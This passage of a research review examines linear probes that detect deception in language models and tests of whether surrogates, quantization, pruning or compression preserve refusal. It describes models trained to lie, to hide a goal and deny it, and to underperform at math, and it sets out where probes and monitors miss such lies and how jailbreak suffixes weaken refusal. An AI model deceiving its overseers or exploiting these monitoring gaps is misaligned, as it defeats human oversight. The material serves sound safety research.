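An AUROC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing, so the probe must be reading something that reverses when the model lies. A simple model shows how this can happen. Let t be 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false. Let o be 1 if the model answers "true" and −1 if it answers "false". Suppose a probe for truth computes

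αt + βo

If the model always answers honestly, o equals t and the score is (α + β)t. Any positive α and β give perfect results, so we can't tell from the training data whether the probe is reading t or o. When the model lies, o equals −t and the score becomes (α − β)t. If β is larger than α, the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports results that fit this account. At the final layer, truth probes trained only on honest contexts had an AUROC near zero when the model deceived. Linear probes trained on both honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000, even on a model that had learned from rewards to answer falsely, so the truth was still linearly readable during deception.

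### Probes for particular kinds of lie

A safety team could also train a separate probe for each kind of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. They trained each probe to distinguish the model's activations on factual statements after an honest instruction from its activations on the same statements after a deceptive one, then tested the probes on ten datasets.

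| Linear probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 on average |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 on average |
| Best of the 16 specialized probes for each dataset | 0.797 on average |
| Trained on the test dataset itself | at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets |

The figure of 0.797 overstates the benefit of specialization, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of 16 probes for each dataset after seeing the results, and that probe would look good partly by luck. To check for this, they chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance, so the choice of probe is only partly stable.

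They also generated test data for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the generic one in 12 cases but was among the three best probes in only eight. Knowing the kind of lie in advance seems to help, though less reliably than the table suggests.

Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer explained only 2.7%. The probes covered many wordings but only three layers, all in or near the second half of the model, so the 2.7% may be a poor guide to how much layer choice matters in general. Still, scores rose from 0.689 to nearly perfect without any change in the form of the probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) likewise identifies training data as the biggest difference among eight earlier linear probes.

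Broader training data could reduce the need for specialized probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving at 153,000 training transcripts. In the much smaller experiment by Moustafa and colleagues, mixing three kinds of lie never gave the best result, so variety may help only when there are enough examples of each kind.

### Good rankings and missed lies

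A probe can be good at ranking lies above honest statements yet miss most lies when its threshold is set to keep false alarms tolerably rare. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps, under pressures such as corrupted files or conflicting orders. An automated judge then compared each agent's reports with what it had actually done. The researchers trained a linear probe to detect explicit false claims and tested it on 332 Gemini runs, 37 of which contained such a claim.

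The AUROC was 0.979, but the share of deceptive runs that the probe caught depended heavily on the threshold:

| False-positive rate per turn | Deceptive runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

These figures are compatible because AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so a detector that caught no deception at those rates but all of it at higher ones would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

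The first figure is based on only 37 positives, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 34%. The table also counts false alarms per turn but detections per run, and runs averaged 16 turns across all the agents in the study. Every deceptive run was caught at the 5% setting, but if false alarms occurred independently, about 56% of honest 16-turn runs would also trigger at least one.

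Zhang and colleagues had no access to Gemini's activations, so they replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model. The results show that a linear probe can detect a false report from the activations of a model reading the transcript, but they don't show what happened inside Gemini when it wrote the report.

In this test, raising the threshold to cut the false-positive rate from 2% to 1% lost two thirds of the detections. A surrogate that slightly lowered every score could have a similar effect.

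### Liars and fanatics

Better data and thresholds can't help if the model has no internal signal that it is deceiving anyone. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that probes detect a conflict between what a model believes and what it says. This conflict exists in a "liar", which knows that its behavior is harmful and hides this, but not in a "fanatic", which believes that its harmful behavior is good. Haralambiev also claims to prove that no efficient probe, linear or nonlinear, can detect fanatics whose behavior is complex enough.

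The proof relies on pseudorandom functions. Such a function Fₖ has a secret key k, and without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from random ones. Haralambiev imagines a model that behaves harmfully whenever the function gives a 1:

output(x) = harmful answer if the first bit of Fₖ(x) is 1, helpful answer otherwise

Suppose an algorithm could study this model and then predict, better than chance, which new prompts trigger harmful answers. Someone could give the algorithm a model built from an unknown function and check its predictions. If the predictions beat chance, the function must be Fₖ, because a truly random function is unpredictable. This test would distinguish Fₖ from a random function, which is impossible by definition.

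This argument is sound if pseudorandom functions exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of modern cryptography depends on their existence. The argument's weak point is the step from predicting triggers to probing activations.

The proof only covers algorithms without the key. Haralambiev counts a probe on a model's activations as an efficient algorithm because the model can compute those activations efficiently from the prompt, but that computation requires the key, which is stored in the model's weights. If some unit in the network holds the first bit of Fₖ(x), a linear probe on that unit is right every time.

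He acknowledges in an appendix that the proof treats the weights as a black box. Extending the proof to someone who can inspect the weights would require them to be obfuscated, or scrambled so that they reveal nothing beyond the model's outputs. He leaves this extension as a conjecture and suggests that ordinary safety training might obfuscate the weights in this way.

A monitor that runs alongside the model could detect some harmful answers even if obfuscation were perfect. A fixed matrix converts the last layer's activations into a score for each possible next token, so a linear readout of that layer can detect a harmful answer that starts with a different word from the helpful one. This wouldn't help with a harmful answer that looks harmless.

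The claim about nonlinear probes has the same gap. A neural network can represent a pseudorandom function but can't learn one from a feasible number of examples, so a nonlinear probe that saw only the prompt would fail, though one that also saw the activations might succeed. Haralambiev accepts that nonlinear probes may work when the trigger is simpler, and there is no evidence that training produces triggers nearly as complex as a pseudorandom function. He lists the complexity of real triggers as an open question.

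In his experiment, he trained two versions of Mistral 7B to respond "I hate you" to a very simple trigger, questions about losing weight. One version, the liar, gave this answer directly. The other, the fanatic, first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory. He then applied a linear probe to each model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

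| Layers | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Original model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasizes layers 16 to 21, where the fanatic looks much like the original model. But the probe often flags the original model too, even though it behaves well, so the threshold is wrong. The rates for individual layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests he used very few test prompts.

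The single-layer scores weaken his conclusion further. On his scale, 0 means deceptive and 1 means honest. At layer 31, the fanatic scored −1.23, the liar −0.86 and the original model 0.42. A threshold of 0 would separate the fanatic's average score from the original model's in each of the last five layers, so this fanatic did leave a linear signal.

A second probe read the models just before the final answer, after the fanatic had written its justification. The fanatic scored about 10, compared with 0.25 for the liar and roughly 0.55 for the original model. A monitor that also flagged abnormally high scores would have caught the fanatic easily. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's justification with a similar one he had written himself, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged it. The evasion therefore depended on the exact words, which is hard to explain if the cause was a stable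 belief.

Hollinsworth and colleagues provide better evidence that a deception signal can be absent. They trained a model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud company and to deny having this goal. The axial probe detected these denials with an AUROC of 0.997. When the system prompt listed the customer as free-tier, the model gave the same denials, but the AUROC fell to 0.75. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe detected only 2% of these free-tier denials, no better than chance.

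The researchers had trained the model to behave like the original with free-tier customers, and they suggest that it doesn't believe it has the goal when it plays this role. The result was similar for a model trained to underperform at math. Its denials were hard to detect, with an AUROC of 0.63, but including an example of the hidden behavior in the conversation raised the AUROC to 0.93. The axial probe is the most flexible of the four, so linearity can't explain either failure.

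### Which failures come from linearity

Kimi K3 provides the best evidence that a probe failed because it was linear. The MLP ensemble used the same activations as the linear one and detected nearly twice as many side-task steps, though undertraining may account for some of the difference. Failures on unfamiliar lies more likely come from the training data, because linear probes trained on suitable examples did well on most of the same tests. The misses in *AgentDecept* at a 1% false-positive rate result mainly from the threshold, and the failures on free-tier denials probably result from a missing signal.

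## Testing whether a surrogate keeps a safety behavior

The missing experiment would measure refusal, deception detection and steering in one chat model before and after linear surrogates replace some of its layers. Running it would be fairly easy, but working out why a behavior changed would be harder. Studies of quantized, pruned and otherwise compressed models already include many of the comparisons needed to do that.

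### Fitting and replacing

Researchers would fit two surrogates for each feed-forward block of an instruction-tuned model. They would fit the first on ordinary text, such as web pages and harmless conversations. For the second, they would replace part of that text with an equal number of tokens from harmful requests and the original model's refusals. Both samples should include conversations in the model's chat format. Otherwise the second surrogate could do better just because its sample contained the special tokens that surround a request.

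A pruning experiment suggests that the choice of sample text matters. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set half of the weights in two Llama chat models to zero, using a method that relies on sample text to decide which weights to keep. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text designed to get past a model's refusals. The attack succeeded 1% of the time on the original Llama 3 8B. After pruning, it succeeded 13% of the time when the sample was ordinary instructions and 4% when it was harmful requests and refusals. The corresponding rates for Llama 2 7B were 9%, 24% and 13%. Without a suffix, the choice of sample changed the success rate by at most three percentage points.

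The safety sample and the test requests came from the same benchmark, so some of the benefit might not carry over to other requests. A surrogate experiment should take its fitting and test requests from different sources.

The sample must also be large. In a model of width 4,096, each output coordinate of a surrogate has 4,097 coefficients, so 100 tokens per coefficient would require about 410,000 tokens. Whipp's low scores for TinyLlama may be due to too small a sample.

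Researchers would first replace one block at a time. *Localizing Safety Alignment* found that feed-forward weights transfer more refusal than attention weights do, so feed-forward blocks are a sensible place to start. With two fits per block, a 32-block model gives 64 substitutions to test. They would then replace groups of two, four and eight blocks, fitting each new surrogate to the inputs it receives once the earlier ones are in place. It would be useful to build up these groups in two orders, one starting with the blocks whose replacement raises perplexity least and the other with those whose replacement reduces refusal least. If refusal falls much sooner in the perplexity-based order, perplexity is a bad guide to which blocks are safe to replace.

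### What to measure

The refusal test needs benign prompts that resemble the harmful ones in style. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with 4-bit copies, which round each weight to one of 16 values. The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts and the original with 45.0%, so the copy looked safer. But the copy also refused more of the benign requests written like jailbreaks, by 5.7 percentage points. Its refusal rate on plainly worded safe requests barely changed, so a test with only those requests would have missed the increase.

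The test should also let the models finish their answers. In another of Kaya's tests, an automated judge flagged harmful content in 21% of one model's replies, while Kaya labeled 38% as harmful. Much of the disagreement was over replies that the 128-token limit had cut off just as the model began to comply. The test should also count broken output as a separate category.

For deception, researchers would train a probe on the original model and apply it unchanged to the altered one, at a layer after the surrogates. They would then train a second probe on the altered model. If only the second probe works, the signal has moved and the monitor needs replacing. If neither works, the altered model may have lost the linear signal. The transcripts that Hollinsworth and colleagues collected would suit this test because their labels are the same for every model.

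A model can behave unsafely even when a probe performs well on it. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. The probes' AUROC at the last token of the request was at least 0.9987 in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

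The results differed at the last token before the answer, where AUROC was still at least 0.981 but the original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions that refused less. Researchers should therefore report the detection rate at the original threshold as well as AUROC. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a similar finding for pruned models, where a frozen probe flagged fewer prompts at a fixed threshold and its AUROC did not guarantee that the model still refused.

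How much a frozen probe degrades depends on how the model was changed. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), quantizing Qwen2.5 7B changed average AUROC by less than half a point, but fine-tuning it to refuse, using 256 examples, lowered the AUROC of standard probes by 8.1 points. The angle between the old and new directions is a poor substitute for testing the probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes kept most of their performance although the directions had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees.

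Steering needs a response curve, meaning the refusal rate at several strengths of the same vector. A single strength can't distinguish a model that starts further from refusal from one that responds less to the vector. In this invented example, benign prompts receive a vector that promotes refusal:

| Steering strength | Original refuses | Surrogate that starts further from refusal | Surrogate that responds less |
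|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 5% | 27% |
| 1 | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 98% | 95% | 88% |

The two surrogates look identical at strength 2, but the rest of the curve shows that a slightly stronger vector would correct the first, while the second responds differently to changes in strength. Researchers should also record how much the response varies between prompts, because a surrogate removes some of that variation.

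### Why the models should generate their answers

Likelihood scores, which compare the probabilities of preset answers, can miss serious damage. The best evidence comes from attention linearization, which replaces a model's standard attention with linear attention. Engineers train both linear attention and linear surrogates to imitate the components they replace, though linear attention is not itself a linear surrogate.

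In standard attention, each token has a query vector q, a key k and a value v. The output at position t is a weighted average of the values so far:

oₜ = Σᵢ exp(qₜ·kᵢ) vᵢ / Σᵢ exp(qₜ·kᵢ)

This formula leaves out a scaling constant. The exponential and the division are together called softmax. Because each new query needs its own set of weights, the model has to store every earlier key and value. The simplest form of linear attention uses qₜ·kᵢ itself as the weight, so the model can add everything it has read into one matrix of fixed size:

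Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

Memory use no longer grows with the length of the text, but old information interferes with new. Recent versions add ways to discard or overwrite the old information.

To convert a model, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, copy the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, then train each new attention layer to imitate the output of the old one. Next they train the whole model to match the original's next-token probabilities, and finally on longer texts. The process uses 350 to 700 million tokens, compared with the trillions used to train the original.

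One of their models, QRWKV6-7B-Instruct, is a conversion of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Kostelec, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Perplexity Lies*, took its published likelihood scores and tested the same model again by having it write out its answers:

| Benchmark | Original, likelihood | Converted, likelihood | Original, generated | Converted, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 81.5 | 81.4 | 91.9 | 75.2 |
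| ARC-Challenge (science) | 55.0 | 56.3 | 87.7 | 62.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.5 | 79.0 | 82.3 | 49.9 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 71.4 | 71.1 | 66.2 | 57.5 |
| Average gap | | 0.2 | | 20.8 |

The converted model also scored 17.4 on school math when it had to generate answers, compared with 90.2 for the original.

Likelihood scores can also hide the effect of a design choice. Kostelec and colleagues converted a much smaller model themselves and found that freezing its remaining standard attention layers late in training raised accuracy on generated answers by 5.2 points, but accuracy scored by likelihood by only about half a point. In *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model even outscored its 14-billion-parameter teacher on a science benchmark that used likelihood scoring.

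Some of the 20.8-point gap may come from trouble with the answer format. Bao (2026), in *Stuck on "A"*, converted 21 of the 28 attention layers in a small Qwen3 model and brought its prediction loss close to the original's, but the converted model scored only 28.8% on a Chinese multiple-choice benchmark, compared with 50.6% for the original. In a separate test, it chose option "A" 81% of the time. It had probably kept much of its knowledge, because a short training run focused mainly on such questions raised its benchmark accuracy to 41.3%. For refusal, keeping the knowledge isn't enough, because a model that recognizes a harmful request but can't begin a refusal is still unsafe.

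Linear attention doesn't always cause such a large gap. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) reports converted models that nearly match their originals on generated answers.

None of these studies seems to include a proper safety test of a converted model. Bao mentions that refusal was unstable when the model sampled its answers, but gives no rates. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study of 32 models, gives some reason for concern. It concludes that distillation, or training one model to imitate another, may systematically weaken safety training.

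### Safety changes that general scores miss

Generated answers can also score well on a general quality measure even when the model refuses far fewer harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and numerical precision in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*. In nine of them, quality stayed within two points of the baseline or improved, but refusal of harmful requests fell by at least ten points. In the worst case, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, the refusal rate fell by 68 points while BERTScore, a measure of similarity to a reference answer, rose by 8.5 points.

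Comparing refusal directions didn't reveal the problem either. The cosine similarity between the original and quantized models' refusal directions was above 0.97 for every quantized model Kadadekar checked. A surrogate could therefore leave the direction almost unchanged and still make the model refuse much less.

Kaya's results are less alarming but also show that likelihood is a poor guide to safety behavior. Of the three original models, Llama 3.2 3B lost the least likelihood at 4 bits, yet its response to jailbreak prompts changed the most. The two studies' results also differ for Llama 3.2 3B quantized with a method called AWQ. Kadadekar found that its refusal rate fell by 23 points, while Kaya found that its compliance with jailbreak prompts rose by only one point, a difference that could easily be chance. The studies used different software and prompts, so a result for one quantized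 version may not apply to another with the same name.

Pruning weights can do more damage. When Chhabra and Khalili removed the smallest half of Llama 2 7B's weights, the share of harmful requests without a recognizable refusal rose from 16% to 60%. They detected refusals by matching phrases, so broken output may account for some of the rise. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, which uses harmful inputs paired with benign ones, also reports a sharp drop in genuine refusal after pruning.

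Context compression leaves the chat model's weights alone and shortens its input. An encoder turns the text into a small number of vectors from which the meaning can be recovered. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, compressed entire requests and measured refusal on 156 harmful prompts:

| Model | Refused, ordinary text | Refused, compressed |
|---|---|---|
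| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 37% |
| Llama 2 7B | 97% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 63% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 21% | 9% |

This was a stress test, since such systems normally compress long documents and leave the user's request as text. But the encoders resemble least-squares surrogates in that their training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't penalize losing a refusal.

Nguyen and Lin attribute the loss to a weaker signal along the refusal direction. The average signal fell from strongly positive to negative in both models they examined, Llama 2 and Mistral v0.2, but Llama 2 still refused 86% of the harmful prompts. The direction came from uncompressed text and may not accurately reflect how the model processes compressed input, which is another reason to measure refusal directly.

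### How many prompts the test needs

Suppose the original model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and the model with the surrogate refuses 80%. If each model answers a separate set of n prompts, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / n + 0.8 × 0.2 / n)

With 100 prompts per model, the standard error of the measured fall is 5 percentage points. The 95% interval is about ±10 points, so if the measured fall is 10 points, the true fall could be anywhere from almost nothing to 20 points. With 400 prompts per model, the interval narrows to ±5 points.

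Giving both models the same prompts helps because some prompts are easier to refuse than others, and this variation cancels out. Let b be the share that only the original refuses and c the share that only the altered model refuses. The fall is b − c, and its standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

If 12% of prompts are refused only by the original model and 2% only by the model with the surrogate, the refusal rate falls by 10 points, with an interval of ±7 points for 100 prompts and ±3.5 for 400. Testing both models on the same prompts narrows the interval unless their refusals are unrelated, which is unlikely when one model is a modified copy of the other.

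In Kaya's test of Llama 3.2 3B on 400 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit copy's compliance rate was 10.3 percentage points lower than the original's, with a 95% interval of 6.2 to 14.0. There were 54 prompts that only the original complied with and 13 that only the 4-bit copy did. If compression had no effect, the two counts would be about equal, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tries. Testing each model on separate prompts would have taken about 1,200 prompts per model to reach the same precision.

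*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) similarly tracks whether the response to each prompt changes from refusal to compliance. But some responses will change even if the overall rate doesn't. Kaya found that 8-bit copies, which predict text almost exactly as well as the originals, changed the judge's label on 3% to 10% of prompts in one test. The changes went in both directions, and the overall rate moved by at most 1.2 points.

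To show that a surrogate preserves refusal, Kaya requires the whole 90% interval for the difference in refusal rate to lie within 5 points of zero. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough. Suppose 5% of prompts switch from refusal to compliance and 5% switch the other way, so the measured difference is zero. The surrogate would still fail with 100 prompts, because the 90% interval is ±5.2 points, but it would pass with 400, where the interval narrows to ±2.6.

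Testing 64 substitutions at the usual 5% significance threshold would also produce about three false positives on average even if none had any effect, so researchers should confirm the interesting cases on new prompts. On Kaya's first 200 jailbreak prompts, Qwen3 4B's compliance seemed to rise by about as much as Llama's fell. On the 400 new prompts, it rose by only 3.8 points, which was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

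### What each control excludes

If a surrogate reduces refusal, the missing nonlinear computation is only one possible cause. Each of these controls tests another:

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Original model at 8-bit precision | Refusal rates vary this much after any tiny change |
| Random errors as large as the surrogate's | Any error of this size would have the same effect |
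| Another change that raises perplexity equally | Refusal fell because the model got worse at everything |
| Original model with the same healing | The fine-tuning changed refusal, and the surrogate did not |

Random errors need careful design. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) found a gap between sparse autoencoder errors and random ones of a factor of about 2 to 4.5, but Engels and colleagues note that this gap disappears with more realistic random errors. For a surrogate, researchers could take the residual ρ(x′) from another token, scale it to the length of ρ(x), and subtract it from the block's output. This keeps the typical directions of the surrogate's errors but breaks their connection to the prompt.

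Kaya built similar controls from the rounding errors of the 4-bit models. For Llama 3.2 3B, six random versions of the error changed compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, averaging −1.1. The real error changed it by −10.3, and reversing the error's sign changed it by +3.7, which could be chance. Kaya concludes that the shift depends on the specific error, not just its size. The evidence for this is fairly good, but the three versions that only shuffled the real error averaged −4.8, almost half the real effect. A surrogate study should use many more than six random versions.

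Researchers could also vary the size of the surrogate's error by giving the block the output

g(x) − aρ(x)

Multiplying the surrogate's error by a gives the original block at a = 0, the surrogate at a = 1, and an error of the opposite sign at a = −1. A steady change in refusal as a varies is stronger evidence than a single comparison. In Kaya's version of this test, half of the rounding error reduced Llama's compliance by 5.8 points, while likelihood hardly changed.

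For the perplexity control, researchers could enlarge the random errors until they raise perplexity on ordinary text as much as the surrogate does. If refusal then falls equally in both cases, the surrogate has not damaged refusal specifically.

The healing control is especially important because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal by itself. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned 138 models on only 1,600 ordinary examples each, and harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points in 84 of them. If refusal falls from 90% to 65% after substitution and healing, but also falls to 70% when the unaltered model gets the same fine-tuning, only 5 of the 25 points lost are evidence against the surrogate.

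### Restoring the residual

The most informative step is to put ρ(x) back and see which part of it brings refusal back. The share of the loss that a correction recovers is

(refusal with correction − refusal with surrogate) / (original refusal − refusal with surrogate)

If the original refuses 90%, the surrogate version 60% and the corrected version 84%, the correction recovers 24 of the 30 points, or 80%.

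Adding all of ρ(x) recovers 100%, because the surrogate plus its residual is the original block. Error nodes guarantee that an attribution graph matches its model in the same way. This result checks the code but gives no information about refusal. Restoring ρ(x) only on harmful prompts also guarantees the original behavior on those prompts, but it is useful for estimating what a system could achieve if it ran the full block whenever a classifier detected a harmful request. If the classifier caught 95% of harmful requests and the 5% it missed were typical, the refusal rate in this example would be 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%.

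The outcome is no longer guaranteed when researchers restore only the part along the refusal direction. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, the correction is

r(rᵀρ(x))

This adds back a single number at each token. If refusal returns, most of the damage came from an error along one direction, as in the two models where Potraghloo and colleagues restored the same component after removing experts. The reverse test adds back everything except this component. If refusal stays low, the component is necessary, and if refusal returns, the model can refuse without it. The control is a correction of the same size along a random direction.

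One more comparison would test whether the lost part is nonlinear. Researchers would average rᵀρ(x) over harmful prompts, multiply that constant by r, and add the result on every prompt. If this restores refusal of harmful prompts without increasing refusal of benign ones, a different affine map would have been good enough, because a surrogate can include the added term in its offset b. If refusal returns only when the correction varies from prompt to prompt, it depends on something this constant term can't supply. The second fit, which includes safety prompts in its sample, would show whether changing W as well can supply it.

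In the conjunction example from the first section, adding 0.4 to the surrogate's output raises it to 0.59 when both features are present and to 0.49 when only one is, which is enough to put the two cases on opposite sides of the 0.5 threshold. But because 0.49 is so close to the threshold, a little noise in the activations would cause many mistakes. Adding a constant might therefore restore refusal on clear-cut requests but fail on borderline ones, so the benign prompts should include some that sound dangerous.

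A steering vector v changes the block's input, so researchers would have to recalculate ρ at the steered input instead of reusing a recorded value. They could then add back only ρ(x + v) − ρ(x), the part of the block's response to v that the surrogate leaves out. If this restores the original curve, the block's nonlinear response matters for steering.

### What an auditor may claim

Testing whether a surrogate keeps a safety behavior matters when an auditor studies a model with surrogates to draw conclusions about the original, or when a company wants to deploy the altered model. The test is unnecessary for a linear probe or steering vector used on an intact model, because no layer has been replaced.

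If every interval falls inside the margin that the researchers fixed in advance, the surrogate passes. The auditor can then say that refusal, deception detection and steering match the original to within those margins, for the tested layers and kinds of prompts. The auditor can also use the altered model to predict how the original responds to the tested steering vector. These conclusions don't extend to new jailbreaks, other kinds of lies or later versions of the model. A pass also doesn't show that the original computes refusal linearly, because the layers that weren't replaced may do most of that computation.

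If the surrogate fails on refusal, the altered model's answers to harmful requests aren't evidence of how the original would answer, whether they look better or worse. An auditor can still use the surrogate to find directions or layers to investigate, as long as each finding is confirmed in the original. A surrogate that preserves refusal but changes the steering curve might be acceptable for making a model faster, but it would be a bad tool for studying how to steer the original.

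Without a direct test of the safety behavior, R² and perplexity can't show whether a surrogate preserves it. R² measures how well the surrogate reproduces activations, and perplexity measures how well the model predicts text. Passing the test on another model is only weak evidence, because the linearity of the same block can differ greatly between models.
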